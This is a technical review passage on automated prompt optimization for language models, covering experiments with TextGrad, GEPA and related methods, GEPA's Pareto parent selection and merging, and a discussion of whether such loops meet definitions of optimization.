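None of the 12 main comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy. In the six comparisons of naive runs, the *p*-values ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, far above the threshold of 0.0125. Leaving out the answers significantly reduced accuracy in the naive runs on Web of Lies, with both the chain and the single call, but not on the other datasets. Perhaps the proposer could learn what form an answer should take even from a wrong one.

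One result suggested that wrong answers could do harm. On Multistep Arithmetic, the chain did worse when both the training and validation answers were wrong than when only the training answers were (*p* = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). This makes sense, because validation uses the answers directly to choose a prompt. But the test was exploratory and had only five runs per condition.

A test's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the wrong-answer comparisons had 79% power in the naive setting, with 30 runs, and only 12% in the validated setting, with five. The naive results are therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect of wrong answers, though they could easily have missed a smaller one. The validated comparisons would usually have missed even a large effect.

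In a separate test, the researchers extended training to 100 steps, or ten passes over the training set. Accuracy on the training tasks was about the same after ten passes as after one, so they found no evidence of overfitting. The longer training also did not produce prompts that reproduced the wrong answers. These tests had five runs per configuration.

Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly improves answer format and adds general instructions, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or keep answers concise enough for the length limit. The proposer rarely uses an insight from a particular question, so it may not matter much whether that question's answer is right. Claude may also have detected some wrong answers and ignored them.

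The feedback still seems to be useful. When the researchers asked the model to improve the prompt without showing it any tasks, scores rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback based on attempts at the tasks did significantly better than this taskless rewriting on Multistep Arithmetic, and in the naive runs on Web of Lies. The *p*-values in the paper's appendix also support an advantage for feedback in the naive runs on GPQA. Written feedback can therefore help without behaving like a gradient, and an optimizer does not have to use gradients.

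These experiments used one model and one implementation, so the results may differ for others. Yang and colleagues, using older models, saw scores improve over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step, which leaves less to gain later.

### A false rule that raised the score

Melcer and colleagues also tested loops that withheld the correct answers from the proposer. A critic model graded the executor's output as right or wrong, or on a scale from 0 to 100. A second loop used the correct answers to improve the critic's prompt. Using wrong answers again caused no significant loss.

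On Web of Lies, critics that used the scale did significantly worse than direct feedback in naive runs, but may have done better in validated ones. To see how validation helped, the researchers ran 40 more naive trials and 15 validated trials for each number of candidates from one to five. Choosing among five candidates per step did significantly better than naive selection, but testing a single candidate did not. So the benefit seems to come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and less from rejecting bad ones.

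One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a validated run with such a critic. It had eight sections, and tests of each showed that the third clearly affected accuracy. That section told the executor never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false, since some puzzles don't give enough information to determine whether a person is honest. But such cases are uncommon, and the executor was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

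The researchers traced the rule to a batch in which the executor had answered "unknown" to everything. For one puzzle, the critic wrongly stated that all three people were telling the truth, although one person's status could not be determined. The criticism of the outputs generalized this into a claim that the puzzles had definitive answers, and the next two calls carried that claim into the prompt. With direct feedback, the proposer had evidence that "unknown" was sometimes correct and typically wrote a milder instruction, such as trying several approaches first. That advice was more accurate, but the executor often failed to follow it fully and scored lower.

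### Longer chains of criticism

Melcer and colleagues passed criticism back through one output to one prompt. In a system with many calls, the criticism must pass through many more steps. In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), Chen, Deng and colleagues lengthened a programming system from 4 steps to 20 by adding steps that left the code's function unchanged. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000 because each step added its own analysis to the feedback it received. Summarizing the feedback kept it short but removed the details, so a note about an undefined variable could become advice to improve the code's quality. The share of steps that improved after receiving summarized feedback fell from 36% to 5%.

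The criticism can also target the wrong step. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens in a system that retrieves information and then writes an answer. The criticism may become too vague before it reaches the retrieval step that caused the error. The proposer may instead change the answering step's prompt to make up for missing information. Or the proposer may change a retrieval prompt that was working when the answering step made the mistake.

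On HotpotQA, TextGrad scored 24.9, compared with 33.9 for plain step-by-step prompting and 44.9 for DSPy with MIPRO. Both papers report these figures, but they share two authors and have identical baseline scores, so the figures probably come from one set of measurements rather than two independent ones.

Chen and colleagues' solution is to use a critic at each step instead of passing criticism backward. The critic improves the step until the step's scores settle, and the program then makes small prompt edits guided by the final result. The method scored 48.7 on HotpotQA but only 22.3 without the second stage, so local criticism alone evidently did not make the steps work well together.

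Huang and colleagues keep the backward pass but try to direct criticism to the steps that caused the error. Each step adds to a shared record instead of overwriting earlier text. A model call then separates criticism of the step from criticism of its input. If only the step is at fault, the earlier steps receive a message that their output was fine. Finally, the program gives more of its updates to the steps with the most faults of their own.

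Four changes raised TextGrad's HotpotQA score from 24.9 to 46.2. When they were added in order, choosing which step to update contributed the most, 8.5 points. The shared record contributed 7.3 points, separating the criticism 4.5, and the messages to earlier steps 1.0.

### Checking the criticism

Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025) designed *TextualVerifier* to catch errors before they spread. It divides reasoning into steps, has a model write several checked versions of each step, chooses among them by majority vote and joins the results. They tested it in TextGrad with Gemini 1.5 Pro, revising individual answers to 412 questions on science and machine learning.

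Checking the evaluation raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, a difference of about nine questions, and took an average of 5.9 extra model calls per question. Checking the revised answers instead lowered accuracy to 65.0%, with a drop of 18.8 points on the machine-learning questions. Checking both gave 67.2%. The checker is also a language model and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another test, which compared four versions of the checker applied only to the evaluation, the best two raised overall accuracy by 5.3 points.

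*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes a different kind of check, in which the proposer receives a list of the tasks that its last edit fixed or broke. In a small experiment on a legal task, an average of 3.1 examples per round changed between right and wrong with this list, compared with 5.2 without it. Results became steadier from round to round, but there was no evidence that accuracy improved.

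## Reflection on transcripts with a pool of prompts: GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also uses written feedback to revise prompts. In one call, the proposer reads the transcripts of a few attempts, together with feedback on them, and writes a new prompt, rather than passing criticism backward from step to step. GEPA also keeps a pool of prompts, so it can build on any of several promising ones instead of always using the current best.

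### The algorithm step by step

GEPA needs a system with one or more prompts, some tasks, a metric, a feedback function and a budget of rollouts. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the program does the following:

1. Divide the tasks into a feedback set, which the proposer learns from, and a validation set, which supplies only scores.
2. Put the seed prompts into the pool as the first candidate. Score them on every validation task and keep each task's score.
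3. Choose a candidate from the pool as the parent, using the Pareto rule explained below.
4. Choose one of the parent's modules to revise. The modules take turns.
5. Run the parent on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set. Record the chosen module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, and collect a score and text feedback for each task.
6. Give the proposer the module's current prompt and these records, and ask for a new prompt.
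7. Copy the parent, replace that one prompt and run the copy on the same three tasks.
8. If the average score rose, add the copy to the pool, note its parent and score it on every validation task. Otherwise, discard it.
9. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out. Then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The test in step 7 takes little compute but is crude. With right-or-wrong scoring, three tasks allow only four possible totals, so some good revisions fail and some useless ones pass by luck. The full validation in step 8 gives a more reliable score, but only for revisions that passed.

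The request in step 6 is for the proposer to identify the task, any general strategy that worked, and all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the transcripts, because the executor may not have those facts later. This probably explains why GEPA's prompts are long and sometimes include details from particular training tasks, such as the query about Madeira in the HotpotQA prompt.

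### The feedback function

Many metrics produce text before they produce a number. A program that tests code, for example, may get an error message from the compiler and then reduce it to a score of 0. GEPA's feedback function returns the text along with the score.

The feedback text can be simple. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions such as mentioning a word at least three times, the feedback function lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed. PUPA is a privacy task in which a trusted model rewrites a user's request before sending it to a more powerful but untrusted one. There, the function gives separate scores for response quality and the amount of personal information leaked. Developers can also add explanations written by human graders.

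A feedback function can also bring in outside knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write programs for a specialized AMD chip. Their feedback function used the programs' errors to look up sections of the technical manuals. GPT-4o's programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of correction. Giving the model access to the manuals raised this to 16.33%, and GEPA raised it to 30.52%. The training and validation tasks were the same because the aim was to solve those particular tasks.

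DSPy's *GEPA in depth* warns against using a metric that returns only a number. GEPA still runs, but the proposer gets only a line stating the score, with no description of what went wrong. The metric can also give feedback on one module at a time, as it did with the missing articles in the HotpotQA example.

### Choosing a parent

A simple search would always revise the candidate with the highest average. GEPA instead looks at the scores on each validation task separately. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and there are four tasks:

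| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

GEPA first lists the candidates that have the top score on at least one task. A leads on tasks 1 and 2, and B leads on task 3. All three tie on task 4, so the list also includes C.

It then removes every candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so it removes C. A and B remain because each is better than the other on at least one task. They form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

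Finally, GEPA picks a parent at random from the frontier, with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)}$$

where *f*(*k*) is the number of tasks on which candidate *k* has the top score, including ties. A has three such tasks and B has two, so GEPA chooses A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A greedy rule would choose A every time and never develop whatever makes B good at task 3. A prompt that combined the strengths of both would average 0.725.

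The rule favors candidates that score highest on a particular task, even if their average is lower. Suppose a fourth candidate scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Its average, 0.625, would be the highest in the pool, so GEPA would return it if the budget ran out then. But it could never become a parent, because it doesn't lead on any task.

This can't happen when the metric only marks answers right or wrong, because a candidate then gets the top score on every task it solves. It also ties for the top score on every task that no candidate solves, which makes the candidates' chances of being chosen more even. If two candidates solve 180 and 150 of 300 tasks, and neither solves 60 of them, they have the top score on 240 and 210 tasks, so GEPA would choose the better one only 53% of the time.

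Agrawal and colleagues compared Pareto selection with two other rules, using Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, IFBench, PUPA and HoVer and keeping the rest of GEPA the same. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.44 points over the seed prompts. Greedy selection, which always revises the best candidate, raised it by 6.05 points, and a beam search that kept the best four candidates raised it by 5.11. In one greedy run, the first revision improved the prompt, but the search used the rest of its budget without finding a better one. On IFBench, greedy selection scored 30.44, below the seed prompt's 36.90.

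### Merging two lineages

Each revision changes one module, so different branches of the search can improve different parts of a system. One branch might improve the prompt for the search query, while another improves the prompt for the final answer. GEPA's optional *merge* step combines these improvements without new text from the proposer.

The program looks for two candidates on the frontier that share an ancestor, where neither descends from the other and both score at least as well as that ancestor. There must also be a module that only one of them has changed. It then builds a new candidate module by module:

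- If only one parent changed the ancestor's prompt, the new candidate gets the changed version.
- If both changed it in different ways, the new candidate gets the version from the parent with the higher average score.
- If neither changed it, the ancestor's prompt stays.

Few pairs meet these conditions, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run. They compared GEPA with and without merging on four multi-module systems.

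| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with merging | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 38.6 | 28.2 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| HoVer | 52.3 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| PUPA | 91.9 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 |

Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini on three of the four tasks but hurt Qwen3 8B on three. The researchers attribute the difference to when the merges happened. They used the same settings for both models, and a merge is most useful once two branches have become good at different things.

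On IFBench, the merged system scored almost nine points below the seed prompt, and timing may not fully explain the gap. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the seed is always in the pool, so the merged system must have done at least as well as the seed on validation. IFBench's test set uses constraints that don't appear in the training or validation tasks, and the merged prompts may have worked badly on those.

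### Comparison with other prompt optimizers

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, TextGrad, and Trace on six tasks, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the executor. Trace also revises a program using feedback and a record of its execution. All the optimizers had about the same number of rollouts. The table shows test scores, with GEPA running without merges.

| Task | Seed prompt | Trace | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
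|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 74.2 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average gain | | +3.27 | +5.64 | +6.11 | +12.19 |

GEPA had the best score on all six tasks. Its lead does not depend on HotpotQA, which accounts for much of every optimizer's average gain. Without that task, GEPA's average gain would be 8.4 points, MIPROv2's 2.8 and TextGrad's 2.5, while Trace would score slightly below the seed prompts.

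TextGrad and Trace received the same metric and the same kind of feedback as GEPA, but neither supports separate feedback for each module, which favored GEPA. GEPA's prompts cost less to use than MIPROv2's because they were up to 9.2 times shorter; MIPROv2's prompts contain worked examples.

GEPA's lead has been smaller in later tests by other researchers. Singhal and colleagues found it level with MIPROv2 on Big-Bench Hard. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models that reason before they answer, starting from one-line prompts. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek improved mainly because more of its answers were complete and in the right format.

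On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model. With Qwen, it tried revisions and then returned the seed prompt. These models already gave short answers and combined facts from several paragraphs without being told to. The setup was also easier than in the original experiment. Each question came with ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, so GEPA had no search queries to improve. Better queries may have produced much of its original gain on HotpotQA.

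### Do the transcripts help?

GEPA changes several things at once, so its results don't show how much the proposer gains from reading transcripts. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) tested this with a search modeled on GEPA. They used Qwen3.5-9B as both executor and proposer. They compared nine versions of the search on five datasets, running each version once per dataset. In each round, the proposer wrote five prompts. Most versions based each prompt on three attempts and then tested it on three tasks.

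| What the proposer saw | Minibatch test | Average gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts only | Yes | 8.0 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | Yes | 7.5 |
| No attempts | Yes | 4.5 |
| A random mix of attempts | Yes | 3.6 |
| No attempts | No | 1.4 |

A proposer that saw only the current prompt and a task description did about as well as one that read a random mix of attempts, as long as the program tested its proposals. This fits Melcer and colleagues' earlier finding that much of the benefit comes from general advice. The task descriptions also covered the required answer formats, so the proposer had some guidance even without seeing attempts.

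Failed attempts clearly helped on one dataset, LiveBench-Math. Prompts based on them raised the score from 34.0% to 67.7%, while the tested prompts written without any attempts reached 46.3%. But on GPQA, the failure-based prompt scored 3.1 points below the seed prompt. Each version was run only once per dataset, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### A fault the proposer never found

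The loop can test only the changes that the proposer generates. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GEPA's official seed prompt for GSM8K. The prompt required the executor's reply to have two labeled fields, first the final answer and then the step-by-step solution. A language model writes its output in order, so the executor had to give the answer before doing any of the working.

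The researchers ran GEPA from this seed with Qwen3-4B as the executor, Qwen3-8B as the proposer, 50 validation tasks and a budget of 500 rollouts. Accuracy on the 1,319 test problems fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. When they swapped the two fields by hand, the executor scored 85.59% without any optimization.

GEPA's proposer added rules about the meaning of "round trip" and the order in which to apply discounts, told the executor to verify its arithmetic, and required the final answer to be a number. But every revision kept the answer field before the solution field. The researchers classified the causes of failure that the proposer had addressed, and field order was not among them.

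The decline didn't show up in validation, where the best score rose from 26% to 38% (13 to 19 of the 50 tasks). A prompt that solves 13.5% of problems would be very unlikely to solve 19 of 50, even if it were the luckiest of several candidates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With GPT-4o Mini as the proposer, the test score was 23.43%, about the same as the seed's. GEPA also made almost no progress (20.67% to 21.68%) from a minimal seed that asked for a final answer and left no field for the working. The evidence that GEPA failed to find the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a defective prompt worse.

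Liu and colleagues designed an alternative, VISTA, which separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model call suggests three possible causes of the failures. Another rewrites the prompt once for each cause, and the program tests all three versions on a minibatch. VISTA also sometimes restarts from a blank prompt. From the same defective seed, it reached 87.57%.

VISTA had a large advantage, however, because its model call usually picks causes from a list that the researchers wrote, and the first item is an answer field placed before the reasoning. When the model had to generate causes without the list, accuracy was only 22.97%. The experiment shows that a checklist of known faults can be very useful, but it doesn't show that VISTA can discover unlisted ones.

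GEPA can recover from a bad seed prompt. In *ESPO*, it started from deliberately weak seeds and raised the average score from 31.1% to 70.9%. One of those seeds instructed the executor to lean toward "negative" when classifying tweets. That kind of fault is probably easy to spot in a transcript, since the errors all go in the same direction. But GEPA's revised prompt for the tweets accumulated redundant rules. It was 1.7 times as long as the prompt from ESPO's own method and scored about six points lower.

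The harm from the GSM8K fault also depended on the executor and the task. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini scored 38.67% on AIME 2025 with the answer first and 40.00% with the solution first. GEPA raised the answer-first prompt's score to 44.00%.

### Spending less on validation

GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. With a minibatch of three, testing a revision takes six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the revision. If the revision passes, scoring it on 300 validation tasks takes 300 more. GEPA uses those 300 rollouts to choose among candidates but doesn't show them to the proposer. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best prompts.

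Validation takes a large share of the rollouts even with a small validation set. In the GSM8K run from the defective seed, GEPA used about 160 rollouts on ten rounds with minibatches of eight. It used another 350 to validate the seed and six accepted revisions on 50 tasks each, so validation took more than two-thirds of the total.

Agrawal and colleagues suggested using a smaller validation set or scoring each candidate on a changing subset of it. The official GEPA library now lets developers replace full validation with their own rule.

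Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, went further and took full validation out of the search altogether. Their method, published in October 2026, has two stages. The first builds a pool of 100 prompts:

1. Choose up to five parents from the pool, with an equal chance for each prompt.
2. Run each parent on 15 training tasks and save the results.
3. Draw five groups of three tasks from those results, each with at least one failure.
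4. For each group, ask the proposer to diagnose the errors and then revise the prompt.
5. Run each revision on its three tasks, and add it to the pool if it beats the parent's saved score.

New prompts don't have to wait for a full validation, so they can become parents right away, and the program can write many revisions at once. In the second stage, the program validates 20 of the 100 prompts and returns the best. One version validates the seed and 19 others chosen at random. Another trains a small neural network to predict prompts' validation scores from their text, and favors prompts that have a high predicted score or differ from those already tested.

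Zhou and Cheng tested both versions on five datasets with two small models, each serving as both executor and proposer. GEPA had 30 full validations, or 9,000 rollouts on most of the datasets, compared with 6,000 for the new method.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 41.4 | 19.4 |
| MIPROv2 | 40.9 | 22.6 |
| GEPA | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| New method, random choice | 45.2 | 22.0 |
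| New method, predicted scores | 45.7 | 22.8 |

The version with predicted scores beat GEPA in nine of the ten comparisons, and the random version beat it in eight. GEPA improved on the basic prompt in only five. The comparison did not equalize the total number of rollouts, because building the pool required rollouts beyond the validation budget. When GEPA and the random version each had 20 validations, the random version took less time overall in eight of ten cases.

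Random choice worked almost as well as prediction, and each version won five of their ten direct comparisons. This may be because any of the ten best prompts is usually good enough when the top prompts are of similar quality. If the program picks 19 of the 99 new prompts at random, it has a 19% chance of including the best one, but an 89% chance of including at least one of the best ten.

The new method also gives every prompt in the pool the same chance of becoming a parent and uses no Pareto frontier. Agrawal and colleagues compared their Pareto rule with a greedy rule and a beam search, which both concentrate on the highest scorers, but not with uniform random selection. GEPA's advantage in that test may therefore have come mostly from exploring varied prompts, and less from the Pareto rule itself. The new method and GEPA differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle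 the question.

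## What a process must do to count as optimization

Researchers call OPRO, MIPRO, TextGrad and GEPA optimizers, yet much of their gain can come from general advice or from trying many prompts and keeping a good one. Whether that counts as optimization depends on the definition. The usual mathematical definition concerns the problem being solved. Of two definitions from AI safety research, one concerns the behavior of a whole system and the other concerns the mechanism inside it.

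### Three definitions

An optimization problem has an objective function to maximize or minimize and a feasible region, which is the set of allowed solutions. An optimization algorithm outputs the best solution or a close approximation. In a prompt loop, the objective is the executor's average score, and the feasible region is every text that fits in the prompt.

A process can count as optimization whatever method it uses. For example, a program can find the lowest point of the parabola *ax*² + *bx* + *c* (with *a* above zero) without any search, because that point is always at *x* = −*b*/2*a*. But nobody knows the best possible prompt, so there is no way to check how close a prompt-optimization loop has come to it. In practice, people call a method an optimizer if it is meant to find an optimum, whether or not it gets near one.

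Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* by its behavior. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so after disturbances. One of the essay's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing

$$(x^2-2)^2$$

The program starts *x* at 1 and repeatedly moves it a small step downhill. If someone changes *x* to 1.8 during the run, *x* still ends at about 1.414. Colliding billiard balls are different, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

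Every basin includes only some starting points. The same program ends at −1.414 if it starts at −1, and it stops immediately if it starts at exactly 0, where the slope is zero.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal mechanism. An optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Useful behavior without this search doesn't qualify. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, and the optimizer was the person who designed it. Flint also excludes the bottle cap, but on the grounds that water that has escaped does not tend to go back in.

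*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) describes a prompt optimizer that makes the search explicit. Each prompt is a state, and each move is an edit, such as shortening the prompt or adding an example. The program keeps editing the prompts that score highest on a development set. On a reasoning task, the score rose from 40% to 80% on that set and from 20% to 50% on the test set. The development set had only five examples and the test set only ten, so these gains amount to two and three more correct answers.

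### The argument in four premises

The argument that a loop such as GEPA is an optimizer has four premises:

1. The loop has a fixed objective over prompts.
2. Feedback on earlier prompts steers the proposals.
3. Candidates survive because they score better.
4. More search reliably gives better prompts, from varied starting points.

A program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition if it has a fixed objective and keeps prompts according to their scores, because it then contains the metric and searches for prompts that score well on it. Flint's definition requires something like the claim about more search. None of the definitions requires feedback to steer the proposals, but such steering would distinguish these methods from blind trial and error.

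Strictly speaking, GEPA's objective is the validation average, which determines the prompt it returns and stays the same function throughout the run. A skeptic can object that GEPA has no single objective, because its rules for accepting revisions, choosing parents and picking the final prompt can disagree, and a judge model may score the same answer differently on different occasions. But a noisy measurement can still have a fixed target. Ordinary neural-network training also estimates its loss from small random batches. Developers want a high average on all such tasks, not only on the validation examples.

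The objection to steering is that a capable proposer may write a good prompt whatever the feedback. Melcer and colleagues' wrong-answer experiments suggest this, as do some results in *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which reports 1,750 optimization runs on nine tasks, including a control in which the proposer received no feedback. On a task about date formats, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote prompts that scored 100% without feedback. But on a task that involved routing support tickets, its prompts without feedback scored 0%, because the seed prompt did not name the queues. When the model was shown four failures with their correct answers, its prompts scored 50%. Feedback seems to matter most when it contains facts that the proposer can't guess.

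*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) tested directly whether scores steer a model's choices, though the model chose training settings instead of prompts. A language model had 20 trials to choose 12 settings for a neural network that predicts the solutions of physical equations. Its first choice, made before it had any scores, typically beat 92% of randomly chosen combinations. The researchers then swapped the scores among the combinations it had already tried and asked for its next choice. In all 18 runs, swapping the scores changed that choice more than a control that only rewrote the same scores in another notation. The extra change was typically about the size of switching one setting. The scores therefore steered the model's choices, but the experiment did not test whether they led to better ones.

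The form of the feedback also matters. In a text-classification experiment in *MoMHa* (2026), the best accuracy was 41.0% when the proposer received only scores, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 57.0% with full transcripts.

### What selection contributes

The program compares candidates' scores and discards the lower-scoring ones, but whether this selection achieves much is harder to establish. In their main comparisons, Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from testing new prompts on validation tasks instead of always accepting them. But each comparison had only an 18% chance of detecting even a large benefit, so this is weak evidence against selection.

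Yang and Shi found that selection matters more when the selected prompt becomes the next starting point. They compared two loops that both returned the highest-scoring prompt they found. The first always revised the seed prompt, while the second revised the best prompt so far. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 67% for the first loop and 91% for the second.

Another of their tasks shows why. The executor had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, whose names were missing from the seed prompt. The proposer received four failures at a time, along with an instruction to copy any useful facts into the prompt. When it always revised the seed, it wrote down four names in every run, and the prompts scored 31.7%. When it revised the best prompt so far, which kept the names added in earlier rounds, it collected 11 or 12 names and the score was 85.6%. On a translation task whose seed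 prompt already listed every label, building on the best prompt raised accuracy by less than two points.

### Does more search give better prompts?

This is the weakest premise. In a test on mathematics problems in *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%. OPRO returned the seed unchanged in every run. A loop can also miss a fault that a person could fix quickly, as happened with Liu and colleagues' defective seed.

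Running more rounds can stop improving results early on. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three methods that use language models to improve programs 40 times, with 200 rounds per run. On one scheduling task, one method needed only 60 rounds per run to reach its best result. On a data-transfer task, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first when they compared the best of 40 runs.

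The starting point can also affect what a loop finds. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) started a loop from either one large function or several small ones, with equivalent instructions. In a competition to predict which spaceship passengers had disappeared, the best program from the small functions beat 86.6% of human entries, compared with 72.7% for the single function. For predicting house prices, the single function did better, at 75.6% compared with 54.6% for the small functions.

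One reply is that Flint's definition only requires an optimizing system to succeed from within its basin. In the bank task, Yang and Shi first ran the loop without the instruction to copy facts. The seed scored zero, and in two of ten runs every revision did too. Those runs had no improvement to build on and were stuck, much like the square-root program at 0. Within the basin, results can be fairly consistent. When *ESPO* repeated GEPA three times from weak seeds, GEPA's average score had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points.

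The premise is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, which is that more search tends to raise the validation score from many starting points, up to some limit. A stricter test would replace the current prompt with a bad one halfway through a run. GEPA should usually recover, because its other candidates would still be in the pool.

### Hard cases

Suppose the proposer is random but the selection is strict. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, generated 160 strings of random tokens and placed each between a text and its label. They kept the string that gave the highest accuracy on 64 training examples. On nine text-classification tasks with models of the time, the winning strings averaged about 10% better in relative terms than the ordinary separator "Answer:", and came within 1% of OPRO-style methods. This is optimization by all three definitions,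 although nothing steers the proposals. It works only when good prompts are common. If a random prompt is good enough with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

On average, a random string had more than a 40% chance of beating the human-written one, so 160 attempts were plenty. If only one string in a million were good enough, 160 attempts would have about a 0.016% chance of finding one. Random sampling will almost never produce a page of advice on search queries like the one GEPA wrote for HotpotQA.

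If the proposer receives shuffled scores but the program selects by the true ones, the loop still optimizes, though perhaps less efficiently. In a similar experiment, *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the past results that guided a language model's hypotheses as it searched over configurations, while a separate statistical model kept the true results. The final outcome was slightly worse on average, but the difference was well within chance. If the program also selects by shuffled scores, the loop no longer optimizes the metric, even though its code still contains a search and an objective, because prompts with high true scores are no more likely to survive than others.

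When people edit prompts by hand, they are the optimizers. A person who tests each version and keeps the better one follows the same procedure as the loop. Manual editing is still the usual method. Nie and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design. Manual editing isn't necessarily worse, but in Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised accuracy by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant, while GEPA raised it by 5.6.

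The remaining case is a skilled proposer with no selection at all, and here there is a real example.

### One pass without a loop

In Coding-Agent Skill Distillation, Singh and colleagues gave a coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5) a file of recorded rollouts and a one-paragraph request for rules that would make the executor more accurate and efficient. The agent could write and run analysis code, but it never tested a prompt. Its output became the executor's new prompt.

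The executor was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. The four benchmarks were household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), customer service for a shop and for a telecom company (τ²-bench), and spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench-Verified). In the main comparison, every method learned from the same fixed set of 35 to 50 tasks per benchmark. In a second comparison, GEPA also received separate validation tasks, as did SkillOpt, another search method that tests its edits. The table gives test accuracy with standard deviations.

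| Benchmark | Original prompt | One pass | GEPA, same tasks | GEPA, extra validation | SkillOpt, extra validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 56.7 ± 1.2 | 83.3 ± 2.3 | 74.0 ± 2.0 | not run | not run |
| Shop | 32.5 ± 2.5 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 39.2 ± 7.2 | 46.7 ± 8.0 | 38.3 ± 10.1 |
| Telecom | 19.2 ± 5.2 | 39.2 ± 8.0 | 17.5 ± 4.3 | 15.8 ± 5.2 | 44.2 ± 5.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 ± 3.1 | 51.3 ± 3.1 | 60.7 ± 3.1 | 56.7 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 2.0 |

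Given the same tasks, one pass gained 16.6 points on average, GEPA 10.9 and SkillOpt 5.3. The spreads are wide, and each benchmark had only 40 or 50 test tasks. On the shop tasks, one pass and GEPA differed by 0.8 points, which is less than one task is worth.

One pass cost about $1.60 per prompt, not counting the original rollouts. SkillOpt cost 22 times as much, while GEPA cost only slightly more, averaging $2.10. GEPA's budget of 120 rollouts was only enough to score the seed and one revision on a set of 50 tasks, but when the budget was doubled on the telecom tasks, GEPA returned exactly the same prompt.

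Singh and colleagues attribute the result to how much evidence the agent could read at once. In the telecom rollouts, it found that the executor had used made-up details to look up a customer in 16 of 50 episodes, and it wrote a rule against this. They argue that a small batch would not reliably reveal such an error. But a random batch of three would include at least one of those episodes 69% of the time, so GEPA's proposer probably had chances to detect it. A better example is a payment step that the executor did not take in any rollout, because a missing step is hard to notice in three transcripts and easier to find by counting actions across all of them.

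They expect search to catch up when it has more data. A search estimates each prompt's score from *n* validation episodes, and the variance of that estimate is

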